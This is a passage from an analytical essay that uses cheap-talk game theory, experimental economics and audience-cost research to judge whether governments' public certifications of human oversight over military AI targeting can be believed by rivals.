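With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The worst 30 per cent of states stay silent and the rival rates them at 0.15, while the others certify and the rival rates them at 0.65. A state at 0.2 would like the rival to rate it at 0.3. Staying silent leaves its rating 0.15 too low, but certifying would make it 0.35 too high, so it stays silent, although it would exaggerate by a smaller amount if it could.

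With a bias of 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero, so every state certifies and the rival's estimate stays at its initial 0.5. The same is true for any larger bias.

Smaller biases allow more than two messages. The same indifference condition, applied at each boundary, makes each group of states 4*b* wider than the one below it. This limits how many groups fit between 0 and 1.

| Bias (*b*) | Most groups that messages can separate | Cut-offs | Reduction in the rival's average squared error |
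|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0% |

Even a bias of 0.01 allows at most seven grades. The grades also get wider towards the top, so the messages distinguish bad oversight from mediocre better than they distinguish good from excellent.

Even a reduction of 63 per cent may not be enough to reassure a cautious rival. As in the running example, the upper half of the scale counts as sound and the lower half as lax. With a cut-off of 0.3, all the sound states certify, and so do the lax states between 0.3 and 0.5. These are 40 per cent of the lax states, so *m* is 0.4 and the posterior is 0.71. An onlooker with the running example's stakes relaxes only above 0.75, so it would remain wary.

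### What a rival should do with a precise claim

Suppose a government announces that its officers independently reassess 97.4 per cent of the targets that its AI proposes. If its bias is 0.1 and nobody can check the figure, the precision adds no information. A rival should conclude only that the government is probably not among the worst 30 per cent, just as it should from a plain certification. A precise scale always leaves room for a small lie, so a coarse claim can be credible when a precise one can't.

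This partly justifies the loose language in declarations on military AI, but not language so loose that every state is happy to use it. The vague phrase "appropriate human judgement" separates good states from bad ones only if some of the bad ones would rather not say it. In the model, the bias determines where the cut-off falls, and the wording doesn't affect it.

Parts of the model fit quite well. The sender knows more than the receiver, and a rival can raise or lower its guard by degrees. Governments that would like to deceive each other may also share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that their interests conflict only partly.

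The single scale is less realistic, since a state may be good at testing and poor at accountability. Having several separate qualities can help the state communicate. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender can credibly rank its own qualities even when it cannot credibly rate any of them. Saying "We supervise our missiles more strictly than our drones" improves the rival's opinion of the missiles but worsens its opinion of the drones, so a state has less reason to say it falsely. The result requires some balance between the two, because a state that cared far more about calming fears of its missiles would rank them first whether or not that was true.

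A rival is also unlikely to know the sender's bias. Suppose it believes the bias is 0.1, and so rates silent states at 0.15 and certifying states at 0.65, when the bias is really 0.2. Every state above 0.2 then prefers to certify, and the true average of the certifying states is 0.6. The rival overrates them by 0.05 on average and cannot detect the error.

Finally, the model has one receiver, but governments make certifications in public, where voters, allies and arms buyers hear them as well as the rival. A government might want its voters to believe that humans control everything and its rival to worry slightly that they don't. The rival then cannot work out the government's bias from the rivalry alone, because the certification may have been written mainly for somebody else.

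### What people do when lying is free

Economists have tested the theory by paying people to play these games. Cai and Wang recruited mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, for *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003 working paper; journal version 2006). A computer showed the sender the number 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender reported a number to the receiver, truthfully or not, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number. Senders earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a fixed bias, which both players knew. No two players met more than once, so partners could not build up trust.

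The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two variables move together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium at each level of bias.

| Sender's bias | True number and message: predicted | Found | True number and receiver's choice: predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
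| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

The main prediction held. As the bias grew, senders revealed less and receivers relied less on their messages. But senders revealed more than the theory predicts at every bias except the smallest. At a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, yet the messages contained information about the number. Cai and Wang saw no sign that this faded over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

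The receivers did not benefit from this honesty. At a bias of 4 they earned 65.8 points a round on average, compared with about 71.6 for a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5. They were right to treat the messages as informative, but they trusted them too much. When a sender reported 5, the true number averaged 3.25 and was most often 1, so a receiver would have done best to choose 3. A government would make the same mistake if it correctly judged a rival's certification to be informative but then relaxed too much.

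Cai and Wang attribute the pattern to differences in sophistication. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed them. Slightly shrewder senders reported the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and slightly shrewder receivers subtracted the bias. Messages stay informative in such a population because not everyone has thought the game through.

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, studied a game closer to international conflict. A defender faced eight challengers in turn. Each challenger chose whether to enter, and the defender chose whether to fight. One defender in three was a strong type that did better by fighting, and the others did better by conceding. Challengers knew these odds and could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers, but could not see its type. After five repetitions without communication, defenders could send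 each challenger a private message saying whether they would fight.

In theory the messages should make no difference, because a weak defender wants to deter challengers as much as a strong one does. But 83 per cent of the first challengers entered when the defender was silent, and only 38 per cent did when the defender sent a threat. Weak defenders also became more likely to fight after threatening to, although fighting left them worse off and later challengers could not know about the threat.

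By the third round, the threats no longer influenced challengers, who could look at what the defender had done instead. Every player had also practised the silent version first, so some of the drop could come from experience. Tingley and Walter note that earlier experiments with conflicting interests had mostly found that costless messages did little, or worked only for a while. Still, their result suggests that a costless statement has the most influence when the listener has little other information. The United States and China have watched each other's armed forces for decades, but each has seen very little of how the other supervises its AI.

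A threat differs from a certification because the sender wants to look dangerous rather than safe, and because a threat concerns what the sender will do. Research on lying is closer to the case of a lax government, which would be making a false factual claim. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments involving more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. In a typical one, a subject privately rolls a die or tosses a coin, reports the result, and earns more for a higher report. The experimenter cannot catch any individual lying but knows how often each result should come up.

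If the best report pays a dollar, purely selfish people would each take a dollar, and honest people would average about 50 cents. The subjects averaged 62 cents, giving up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even when the payment was 500 times larger or they had played up to 50 times. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this reluctance to lie by lowering the sender's payoff for a false message. Its model therefore falls between pure cheap talk and disclosure that cannot be false.

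In the running example, a costless certification would be enough to make the receiver relax if lax governments were as honest as the average experimental subject. When only two results are possible, giving up three quarters of the gain from lying means that about a quarter of the people with the worse result claim the better one. If a quarter of lax states certified, *m* would be 0.25 and the posterior would be 0.8, so the receiver would relax.

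### Students and defence ministries

Experimental subjects may be a poor guide to how defence officials behave. A student who lies about a coin toss gains a little money and faces no penalty beyond a guilty conscience. An official who conceals a weakness in a weapon system may be protecting soldiers' lives, and may regard candour as disloyal. Defence ministries also employ people to think through the strategy fully, whereas the honesty beyond what theory predicts in Cai and Wang's experiment came largely from players who had not done so. Tingley and Walter warn that results from undergraduates do not generalise to state leaders, though they suspect that leaders vary in skill about as much as students do.

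Part of the objection is easily answered, since about half of the people in Abeler and colleagues' data were not students, and they included bankers and nuns. But even a small payment raised 500-fold is far below the stakes of a war. Most of these experiments also had no opponent who could be harmed by believing the lie. In almost a dozen of the studies, the money came from another subject and people behaved much the same, but losing some money to a stranger is very different from dropping one's guard against an enemy.

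The objection that laboratory players are naive weakens only half of the evidence. The finding that messages become less informative as interests diverge doesn't depend on naivety, since professionals who understood their incentives better should show it at least as clearly. The extra honesty seen in the laboratory may not carry over to them. A rival should therefore treat the laboratory figures as a generous estimate of what a costless certification conveys when interests conflict, and babbling, where the certification conveys nothing, as the cautious estimate.

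Governments could be more honest than individuals because an official may need other people's help to lie. A minister who wants to certify lax oversight as adequate may need a lawyer to approve the text and a testing officer to supply a figure, and either might refuse. But each person in the chain may exaggerate only slightly, so that the minister signs a false statement in good faith.

Such scruples seem to weaken when more people can truthfully make the same claim. In their own experiments, with more than 1,600 subjects, Abeler and colleagues raised the chance of a high-paying result from 10 to 60 per cent, and the share of people who lied to get it rose by almost 30 percentage points. They conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest, and a lucky result looks less suspicious when many others have it too. A lax government might likewise be more willing to certify falsely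 once most of its neighbours have certified. If a third of lax governments still held back, *m* would be 0.67 and the posterior 0.6, and the receiver in the running example would stay on guard.

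## Whether a state with weak oversight gains from being believed

In the running example, a certification makes the receiver relax only if fewer than a third of lax states issue one. Reluctance to lie might keep the share that low, but it would be more likely to stay low if many lax states didn't want their rival to think their oversight was sound. Whether they want that depends on what they would gain or lose by being believed. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-signaling" if it passes their test of a claim and "self-committing" if it passes their test of a promise.

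A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true, and *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, does best by doing what it said. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan tells Roberto which of three equally good restaurants she is going to. She wants to eat with him, so she would not name a restaurant she didn't mean to visit, which makes her message self-signalling. It is also self-committing, because once she thinks he believes her, she does best by going there. If the two instead shared a project in which each does better by slacking, whatever the other does, "I will work hard" would be neither, since Susan would want Roberto to believe it whether or not it was true, and would slack even if he did.

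A certification of existing oversight only has to be self-signalling, but governments usually mean it to cover future conduct too. A rival told that "our officers approve every strike" will also take this as a promise that they will keep doing so, and that promise has to be both self-signalling and self-committing.

### A promise worth keeping that still proves nothing

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann published an example of a promise that passes one test and fails the other. In this version, the players are a state and its rival, and each decides whether to keep requiring an officer's approval for every strike or to let its weapons fire without it. The state's payoff comes first in each cell.

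| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps approval** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **State drops approval** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The state does best by matching its rival. It gets 9 rather than 8 by keeping approval if the rival keeps it, and 7 rather than 0 by dropping approval if the rival drops it. Both matching outcomes are therefore stable, and both sides prefer the one with approval, but keeping approval is also much riskier. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps approval, keeping it yields 9*p* on average and dropping it yields 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), so keeping it is better only when *p* is above 7/8.

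Suppose the state promises to keep approval. The promise is self-committing, because if the state thinks its rival believes the promise, it expects the rival to keep approval and then wants to keep it too. But the promise is not self-signalling, because a state that secretly means to drop approval would make the same promise. That state gets 8 if the rival keeps approval and only 7 if the rival doesn't. Aumann concluded that the rival learns nothing from the promise.

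Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help considerably in bringing the players to the better outcome. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether a player chooses a move before or after choosing a message. If the move comes first, Aumann's argument is compelling, because a player who has already defected can only gain by hiding it. If the message comes first, the player may still be undecided and, having made a promise that the other side seems likely to believe, may find that keeping it is the best move.

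### Barcelona and Manchester disagree

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both views on students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds, and in each round one player in every pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper for the other to read. The payoffs had the same structure as Aumann's, with 90 each if both cooperated, 70 each if both defected, about 80 for a lone defector, and between 0 and 50 for a lone cooperator.

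Both players cooperated in 16 per cent of pairings without messages and in 86 per cent when a message came before the move. The students' honesty alone does not explain the increase, because in a separate game where defecting always earned more, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate but kept only about one in ten of those promises.

Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997 working paper; journal version 2001), found something quite different in Manchester. Their 160 subjects played one of two main games, with or without messages. Where messages were allowed, both players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer. In the comparison game, a defector earned 800 points whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to mislead anyone. Pairs in that game agreed to cooperate 148 times, and both partners did so 137 times, or 93 per cent. In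 the game built like Aumann's, a defector earned 900 points if the other player cooperated and 700 otherwise. Pairs made 130 such agreements in that game and kept 32, or 25 per cent.

The payoffs alone do not explain the disagreement. When Charness ran the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with his own procedure, both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairings. He suggests, without claiming to know which explanation is right, that simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than a single message, that handwriting may be taken more seriously than typing, or that the two groups of students may have had different expectations of each other. A promise in this kind of game can therefore work very well or quite badly, depending on details that are irrelevant in the theory.

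The most useful result for certifications comes from a third version of the Barcelona experiment, in which senders moved before writing their message. Both players cooperated in only 38 per cent of pairings. A certifying state is in the same position as these senders, since its oversight is already good or bad when it speaks. Schlag and Vida (2015) give the difference some theoretical support by modelling talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions. Their predictions match the usual intuition about Aumann's game.

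Charness's figures can also be used to estimate *m*, the share of lax states that certify. Of the 85 senders who had cooperated, 84 said so. Of the 95 who had defected, 63 claimed to have cooperated. If sound and lax states behaved like these two groups, *m* would be 0.66 and the likelihood ratio about 1.5. A receiver that began with a 0.5 belief that the state was sound would raise it to 0.6 and stay on guard. This estimate is rough because the students played in separate groups of six, and behavior varied widely between them. In one group, cooperation followed every cooperative message, while in another it followed only 3 of 46.

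A rival might therefore have more reason to believe "we will keep officers in charge if you do" than "our officers are already in charge", provided both sides prefer the outcome in which both keep requiring officers' approval.

### How messages can stop an arms race

Unlike Aumann's players, governments usually don't know each other's payoffs, and a little doubt about a rival's motives can start an arms race that almost nobody wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how this happens and how cheap talk can prevent it.

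In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to acquire a new weapon. If neither does, both get zero. If only one does, it makes a small gain and the other suffers a large loss. Arming also has a cost that varies between states, and each state knows only its own.

Suppose a state loses 2 if it is unarmed when its rival arms, and gains 0.008 if it alone arms. Suppose also that its cost of arming is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Every state would arm if it were sure its rival would, but only the 0.8 per cent of states with a cost below 0.008 would arm if they were sure their rival would not.

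Without communication, those few states are enough to make an arms race certain, although more than 99 per cent of states would rather that neither side armed. A state that expects 0.8 per cent of rivals to arm will arm as well if its own cost is below about 0.024. So 2.4 per cent of states arm, which leads states with slightly higher costs to arm too. As each state follows this reasoning further, the share that arms grows from 2.4 per cent to 5.6, 11.9, 24.5, 49.6 and 99.6 per cent, and finally to all of them.

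Now let both states engage in cheap talk by announcing either "Dove" or "Hawk" before they decide. One would expect every state to say "Dove", since every state wants its rival unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which some do not. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

| Cost of arming | Share of states | Message | What the state then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.067 | 6.7% | Dove | Arms |
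| 0.067 to 0.167 | 10% | Hawk | Arms unless the rival also said Hawk |
| Above 0.167 | 83.3% | Dove | Arms only if the rival said Hawk |

In about 70 per cent of pairings neither state arms, in 18 per cent both do, and in 11 per cent only one does. As the gain from arming alone shrinks towards zero, so does the chance of an arms race.

To show why a state would admit to being a hawk, the next table compares the average loss from each strategy for one state from each group.

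| Cost of arming | Says Hawk | Says Dove, then arms anyway | Says Dove, then trusts other Doves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.027 | **0.023** | 0.136 |
| 0.10 | **0.090** | 0.093 | 0.143 |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.493 | **0.183** |

The state with a cost of 0.10 does not trust a Dove, because one state in fifteen is a false Dove that will arm and inflict the loss of 2. It could say "Dove" and arm anyway, but it would then pay for weapons against every rival. If it says "Hawk", it learns what its rival will do, and when it meets another Hawk, both can safely stay unarmed and save the money. For the state with a cost of 0.03, saving the money matters less than keeping its rival unarmed, so it pretends to be a Dove.

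Both the most peaceful states and the most dangerous ones therefore send the message "dove". A receiver that hears it should slightly raise its estimate of the probability that the sender is the most dangerous kind, from 6.7 to 7.4 per cent. The message is still reassuring because the states in the middle, which would have armed out of fear, have identified themselves. Without them, the chain of fear stops before it reaches the peaceful majority.

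Baliga and Sjöström apply the same roles to history. They read Hitler as a false Dove when he signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935, and Ronald Reagan as a leader who began as a Hawk and later concluded successful arms control agreements with the Soviet Union.

This is encouraging for declarations of whether a state intends to field autonomous weapons, but less so for certifications of oversight. The equilibrium requires that both sides speak and act, and that states determined to arm are rare. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk does not help if striking first brings a large advantage, or if the underlying danger is a false alarm rather than uncertainty about what the other side wants. Much of the fear about lax oversight is that a weapon will fire when nobody wants it to, and a government's sincere wish for peace does not make that less likely.

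### What a lax state wants its rival to think

States with weak oversight may want different things from a rival, and the information value of a certification depends on how many of them want to appear to have sound oversight.

The first case is a lax state that only wants its rival to relax. It may be planning an attack, or may want to face fewer sensors and fewer crews on alert. Such a state gains as much from a false certification as a sound state gains from a true one. If every lax state were like this, *m* would be 1 and the receiver would learn nothing from the certification.

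Another state with weak oversight fears a pre-emptive strike because its rival distrusts its systems and might destroy them before they malfunction. This state seems even more eager to certify them, but if the rival believed the certification, it would be more likely to mistake a misfire for a deliberate attack.

Suppose a distrustful rival strikes first with a probability of 2 per cent, and a trusting one never does. After a misfire, the trusting rival retaliates with a probability of 30 per cent, and the distrustful one with a probability of only 5 per cent because it half expected an accident. If the chance of a misfire is 5 per cent, the state certifies, because certifying brings a 1.5 per cent risk of being attacked and silence brings about 2.2 per cent. If the chance of a misfire is 10 per cent, the risk is 3 per cent with certification and 2.5 per cent with silence, so the state would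 rather its rival knew the truth. The two risks are equal when the chance of a misfire is about 8 per cent. The certification therefore carries some information, since sound states make it and the very worst states don't, but it does not separate sound states from moderately lax ones.

A third kind of lax state gains from seeming to have little control over its weapons, because a rival may hesitate to provoke a neighbour whose drones might respond before the government is consulted. Such a state does not want its oversight to look reliable, so it stays silent or even hints that its weapons can act without approval.

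In the running example, suppose that 50 of the 100 lax states want their rival to relax, 30 fear pre-emption and 20 rely on seeming dangerous. If the first two groups certify, *m* is 0.8 and a certification raises the receiver's belief that the sender is sound from 0.5 to only 0.56. If the 30 that fear pre-emption instead have weapons so unreliable that they prefer to be known as lax, *m* falls to 0.5 and the belief rises to 0.67. The receiver stays on guard in both cases, and would relax only if more than two thirds of lax states preferred not to look sound.

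For an unverifiable certification to be informative, the wish to look dangerous has to be more common among states with weak oversight than among states with strong oversight. A state with excellent oversight may also want its neighbours to think its drones are unpredictable. The difference is plausible where a government loosened its controls to frighten someone, but much less plausible where the controls are loose because of haste or neglect.

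### Statements that provoke a reaction

A state that tries to look dangerous risks frightening a rival into acting against it instead of backing off. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that this risk makes some costless statements informative.

Trager's main example is from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Sending the reply took no resources and German voters did not hear it, yet Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that both governments knew the reply might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy, and that Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria.

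In his model, one state decides whether to threaten a second, which can give way, stand firm or prepare for war, after which it may attack. In one worked case, the second state initially thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that the first would fight over the issue. A threat raises this to 31 per cent, and the absence of a threat lowers it to zero. The second state gives way 66 per cent of the time after a threat and never without one. The threat is informative because it has a 34 per cent chance of provoking a war, which a state with little at stake does not want to risk. If preparations made no difference to the second state's prospects, every state would threaten and nobody would learn anything from it.

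When a determined state thinks that revealing its resolve would almost certainly lead its rival to prepare and fight, it prefers to say nothing and attack by surprise. In Trager's model, some wars happen only because a state kept quiet about resolve it could have conveyed.

A rival that believes a certification usually lowers its guard, which most lax states would welcome. Under Trager's argument, alarming statements therefore carry more weight than reassuring ones. A government that says "our drones will choose their own targets if you jam them" invites its rival to build defences, look for allies or strike first, so it presumably values deterrence highly. Its oversight isn't necessarily lax, because a state with sound oversight might say the same thing if enough were at stake.

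A rival could, however, discourage lax states from certifying by announcing that it will treat every strike by a certified system as an order from the other side's leadership. In the pre-emption example, suppose this doubles the chance of retaliation after a misfire, from 30 to 60 per cent. States would then certify only if their chance of a misfire was below about 3.6 per cent, rather than 8, so a certification would be more informative. But the policy is dangerous because a moderately lax state might still certify, and its next accident would be twice as likely to start a war.

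### Whether commanders' own interests make the claim credible

A more hopeful argument is that a claim about oversight deserves more belief than a claim about restraint. A state that says it has not built a certain weapon is claiming to have given up something useful, so a rival naturally suspects cheating. But commanders want oversight for themselves, because a weapon that does not follow orders can kill its own side's soldiers or start a war that nobody planned. By this argument, a rival has little reason to doubt a state that says it keeps its weapons under control, since the state already has good reasons to do so.

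The argument assumes that commanders want control, and they surely do. But they also want weapons that work when the enemy jams the radio link and that react faster than the enemy's, and in wartime they may value such things more than control. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no steering antenna, which made them harder to stop but also meant that nobody could call them off. The Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need reflects a similar trade-off.

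The argument also assumes that commanders want the kind of control a certification describes, but the two only partly overlap. A commander wants the weapon to hit its intended target and nothing else. A certification may also cover legal review, an officer's right to refuse a target, and records that let investigators work out who was to blame. These constrain the commander as much as the weapon, and a commander who needs to act quickly may see them as a hindrance.

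A state can also want control without having it. An officer who approves nearly every proposed target may sincerely feel in charge, as may the general who reads the officer's reports and the minister who signs the certification. Good intentions make a deliberate lie less likely, but well-meaning officials can still miss a habit of approving everything.

The argument's deepest problem would remain even if all of these premises were true. It gives a rival a reason to think that most states are sound, which raises the prior but leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. Suppose the receiver in the running example accepts the argument and starts with a prior of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The receiver then relaxes because of its beliefs about commanders' interests, before anyone has certified anything.

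The argument is stronger as a defence of promises. A state that promises to keep its weapons from firing on its own troops will want to do so whatever its rival believes, so the rival can reasonably expect the promise to last. A promise not to build a useful weapon is less reliable, because the state may be tempted to break it as soon as its rival relaxes. The rival should also be more careful with a promise that an officer will approve every strike, since approval takes time and commanders may come to resent the delay.

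### When somebody else is listening

So far, the sender has had to consider only its rival. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that adding a second listener can create or destroy a message's credibility.

Suppose a state's rival and a weaker neighbour both hear its certification. The state wants to calm the rival but wants the neighbour to fear its drones. The table shows what the state gains or loses if each audience thinks the state's oversight is sound rather than lax.

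| Audience | Sound state | Lax state |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | +3 | +3 |
| Weaker neighbour | −1 | −4 |
| Both together | +2 | −1 |

Being believed sound hurts the lax state more with the neighbour, because the lax state relies on fear to deter the neighbour, while the sound state has other forces. Both types would like to seem sound to the rival and lax to the neighbour, so neither audience would learn anything in a private meeting. But in public only the sound state gains from certifying, so both audiences can believe the certification.

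A second audience can also make a certification less informative. Suppose a lax state would lose 1 if its rival thought it sound, because it fears that the rival would then mistake an accident for an attack, while a sound state would still gain 3. A private certification to the rival would be credible. But if foreign arms buyers reward either type with 2 for appearing responsible, a lax state gains 1 overall by certifying in public. Both types then certify, so the rival learns nothing from the public certification, although it could have believed a private one.

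A rival that suspects a certification was written for arms buyers could therefore ask the government to repeat it privately, perhaps in the regular US-China dialogue on AI. If the government refuses, the certification was probably meant for a public audience. If it agrees, the rival still has to consider that a private lie is less likely to be punished at home or abroad.

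## When domestic audiences punish a false certification

A minister who privately assures a rival that officers approve every strike can later deny having said so. If the minister says it in parliament, the claim is on record, and voters, legislators or reporters may discover that it was false. Cheap-talk models leave out this risk, which gives a lax state a reason to stay silent. A rival needs some idea of how strong that reason is.

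### From threats to certifications

The idea comes from research on military threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, treats a crisis as a test of endurance between two leaders, either of whom can escalate, start a war or back down at any point. A leader who backs down suffers an *audience cost*, the political damage at home from being seen to break a public commitment. This damage grows the longer the public confrontation lasts, so a leader who is bluffing has reason to back down early. A leader who keeps escalating is therefore probably serious, and the other side can learn this before it has to decide whether to fight. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies, because they have stronger domestic audiences.

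Leaders break threats in full view, by failing to act on them. A false certification is false from the start and may stay hidden for good. For Fearon's argument to cover it, five premises have to hold:

- The government certifies in public.
- Its domestic audience learns that the certification was false.
- The audience disapproves.
- The audience can make the leader pay.
- The rival knows all this when it decides what to believe.

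The first four premises give a lax government a reason to stay silent. If only the fifth fails, certifications become informative, but the rival still ignores them because it cannot see why a lax government would stay silent.

### When a lie stops paying

Let *B* be what a lax state gains if its rival believes a false certification, *q* the chance that its domestic audience finds out, and *K* the price its leader then pays at home. If the state stays silent, it gains nothing and risks nothing. If it certifies and its rival believes it, it can expect to gain *B* − *qK*. So it stays silent only if

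*qK* > *B*.

Suppose *B* is 10 and *K* is 60, measured in the same units. If the chance of exposure, *q*, is 0.1, the expected penalty is 6, which is less than 10, so the state lies. If *q* is 0.2, the expected penalty is 12 and the state stays silent. The state stops lying when *q* passes one in six.

But some governments have more to fear from their voters than others. Suppose that *K* is spread evenly between 0 and 120 among lax states, so the average is still 60, and that these states all expect their rival to believe them. The next table shows how many of them lie and how the receiver in the running example should respond.

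| Chance of exposure (*q*) | States that lie | Share of lax states that certify (*m*) | Posterior | Receiver's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | those with *K* below 100 | 0.83 | 0.55 | keeps guard up |
| 0.20 | those with *K* below 50 | 0.42 | 0.71 | keeps guard up |
| 0.25 | those with *K* below 40 | 0.33 | 0.75 | indifferent |
| 0.30 | those with *K* below 33 | 0.28 | 0.78 | relaxes |

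At a *q* of 0.2 the average lax government stays silent, but a rival is still right to doubt certifications, because 42 per cent of lax governments fear their voters too little to be deterred. In this example, the rival can safely believe certifications only if lax states face a more than one in four chance of exposure.

*K* is easy to overestimate because it includes only the additional support a government loses for having certified. Suppose a government would lose 80 units of support over a stray missile if it had said nothing about its oversight, and 90 if it had certified. Voters would be furious either way, but *K* is only 10. With a *q* of 0.2, the certification adds an expected penalty of 2, which will not deter a government that expects to gain 10 from certifying.

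### What voters say they would punish

Researchers have trouble measuring audience costs from real crises, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid incurring it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by asking Americans about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some respondents read that the president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The United States did not fight in either version, so the difference in approval measured how much respondents punished the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president made the threat, and the gap grew when the president had escalated further before backing down. When asked why they disapproved, 72 per cent objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

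A certification is more like a promise of restraint than a threat, and leaders go back on both. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, but within four months he was planning an attack in Virginia. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested whether voters also punish leaders who break promises of restraint. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and gave each one of six versions of a story about an invasion.

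| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened to intervene | Stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened to intervene, later cited new information | Stayed out | 65% |
| Threatened to intervene | Sent troops | 53% |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | 41% |
| "We will stay out", later cited new information | Sent troops | 51% |

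Threatening to send troops and then staying out lowered a president's approval by 22 points, compared with promising to stay out and doing so. Promising to stay out and then sending troops lowered it by 12 points, compared with threatening to send troops and doing so. The second estimate is less certain (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 19 points), but it suggests that voters dislike broken promises of restraint as well as empty threats.

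The rows with "new information" weaken the case that voters will keep certifications honest. In those versions, the president said that new information had changed the situation and that military experts agreed. This explanation removed almost all of the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out, and after an empty threat it left the president more popular than one who had promised to stay out from the beginning. A government whose weak oversight came to light could offer a similar excuse, for instance that the certification was accurate when its officials wrote it and a later software update changed the system. The excuse would be false if the officials had known the truth all along, but voters can rarely tell. If it worked half the time, it would halve the expected penalty. In the example with *B* = 10 and *K* = 60, the lax state would then lie even at a *q* of 0.2.

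Levy and colleagues suggest one reason why a broken promise does less damage than a broken threat. A threat usually names the event that will trigger it, so the audience can see exactly when the leader failed to act. A promise such as "We will stay out" is vaguer, and many respondents may have understood it to mean "for now". Precise wording in a certification added nothing in the cheap-talk model, but it is useful when an audience might punish a lie, because a later investigator can refute a precise figure but not a claim to exercise "appropriate" judgement.

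Some evidence suggests that audiences can punish inconsistency severely. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, compared backing down with all of a president's other options, including war. They found that audience costs can grow so large that a president would sometimes rather fight a war he will not win. But their respondents were judging a president during an international crisis, which holds people's attention much more than an approval log does.

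In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin studied broken agreements instead of threats. He asked Americans about a presidential decision on trade and told some of them that it would violate an international agreement. Learning of the violation mattered mainly to people who had no firm views on trade. The others judged the decision by whether they liked the policy. Voters who think their country needs faster weapons than China's might judge a false certification the same way and forgive it.

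None of these experiments tested a false statement about a state's own forces. They show that voters disapprove of inconsistency when a researcher points it out, which makes the third premise plausible, but they cannot show how often voters would notice it on their own.

### Why critics find so few cases

In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and reported finding hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats that clearly committed them, because they thought it unwise. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. They also cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. The authoritarian governments that received threats did not see the domestic politics behind them the way the theory requires.

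In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser disputed the claim that democracies have an advantage in making threats. They pointed out that the data behind it included many disputes in which no leader had made a coercive threat. When they looked only at explicit threats, those made by democracies were no more successful than those made by other states.

Defenders of the theory can reply that history is a biased sample. Leaders who know that a bluff would ruin them do not bluff, so large audience costs would rarely be observed even if they shaped every decision. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) tries to get around this problem by fitting a model of crisis escalation to the data and estimating audience costs as part of it. Countries in the model look ahead, so a country may accept a large audience cost today if it expects a long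 peace afterwards, but not if it expects a brief one.

This is a fair reply, but it does not help a rival much. Hardly any government has fallen over a false certification of its military AI, but one would expect that whether lax governments were too frightened to lie or lied freely and nobody found out.

Snyder and Borghard's findings are harder to dismiss when applied to certifications. If voters care about results and national honour regardless of what the leader said, they will punish a disaster about equally with or without a certification, and *K* will be small. And if leaders avoid clear threats, they will presumably avoid clear certifications too. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed on a proposed framework for regulating autonomous weapons. According to the American news site Common Dreams, the United States and Russia pushed to weaken some of its requirements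 for human review of targets that AI proposes. They may have had purely military reasons, but agreeing only to weak wording also makes a government harder to embarrass.

### Audiences in autocracies

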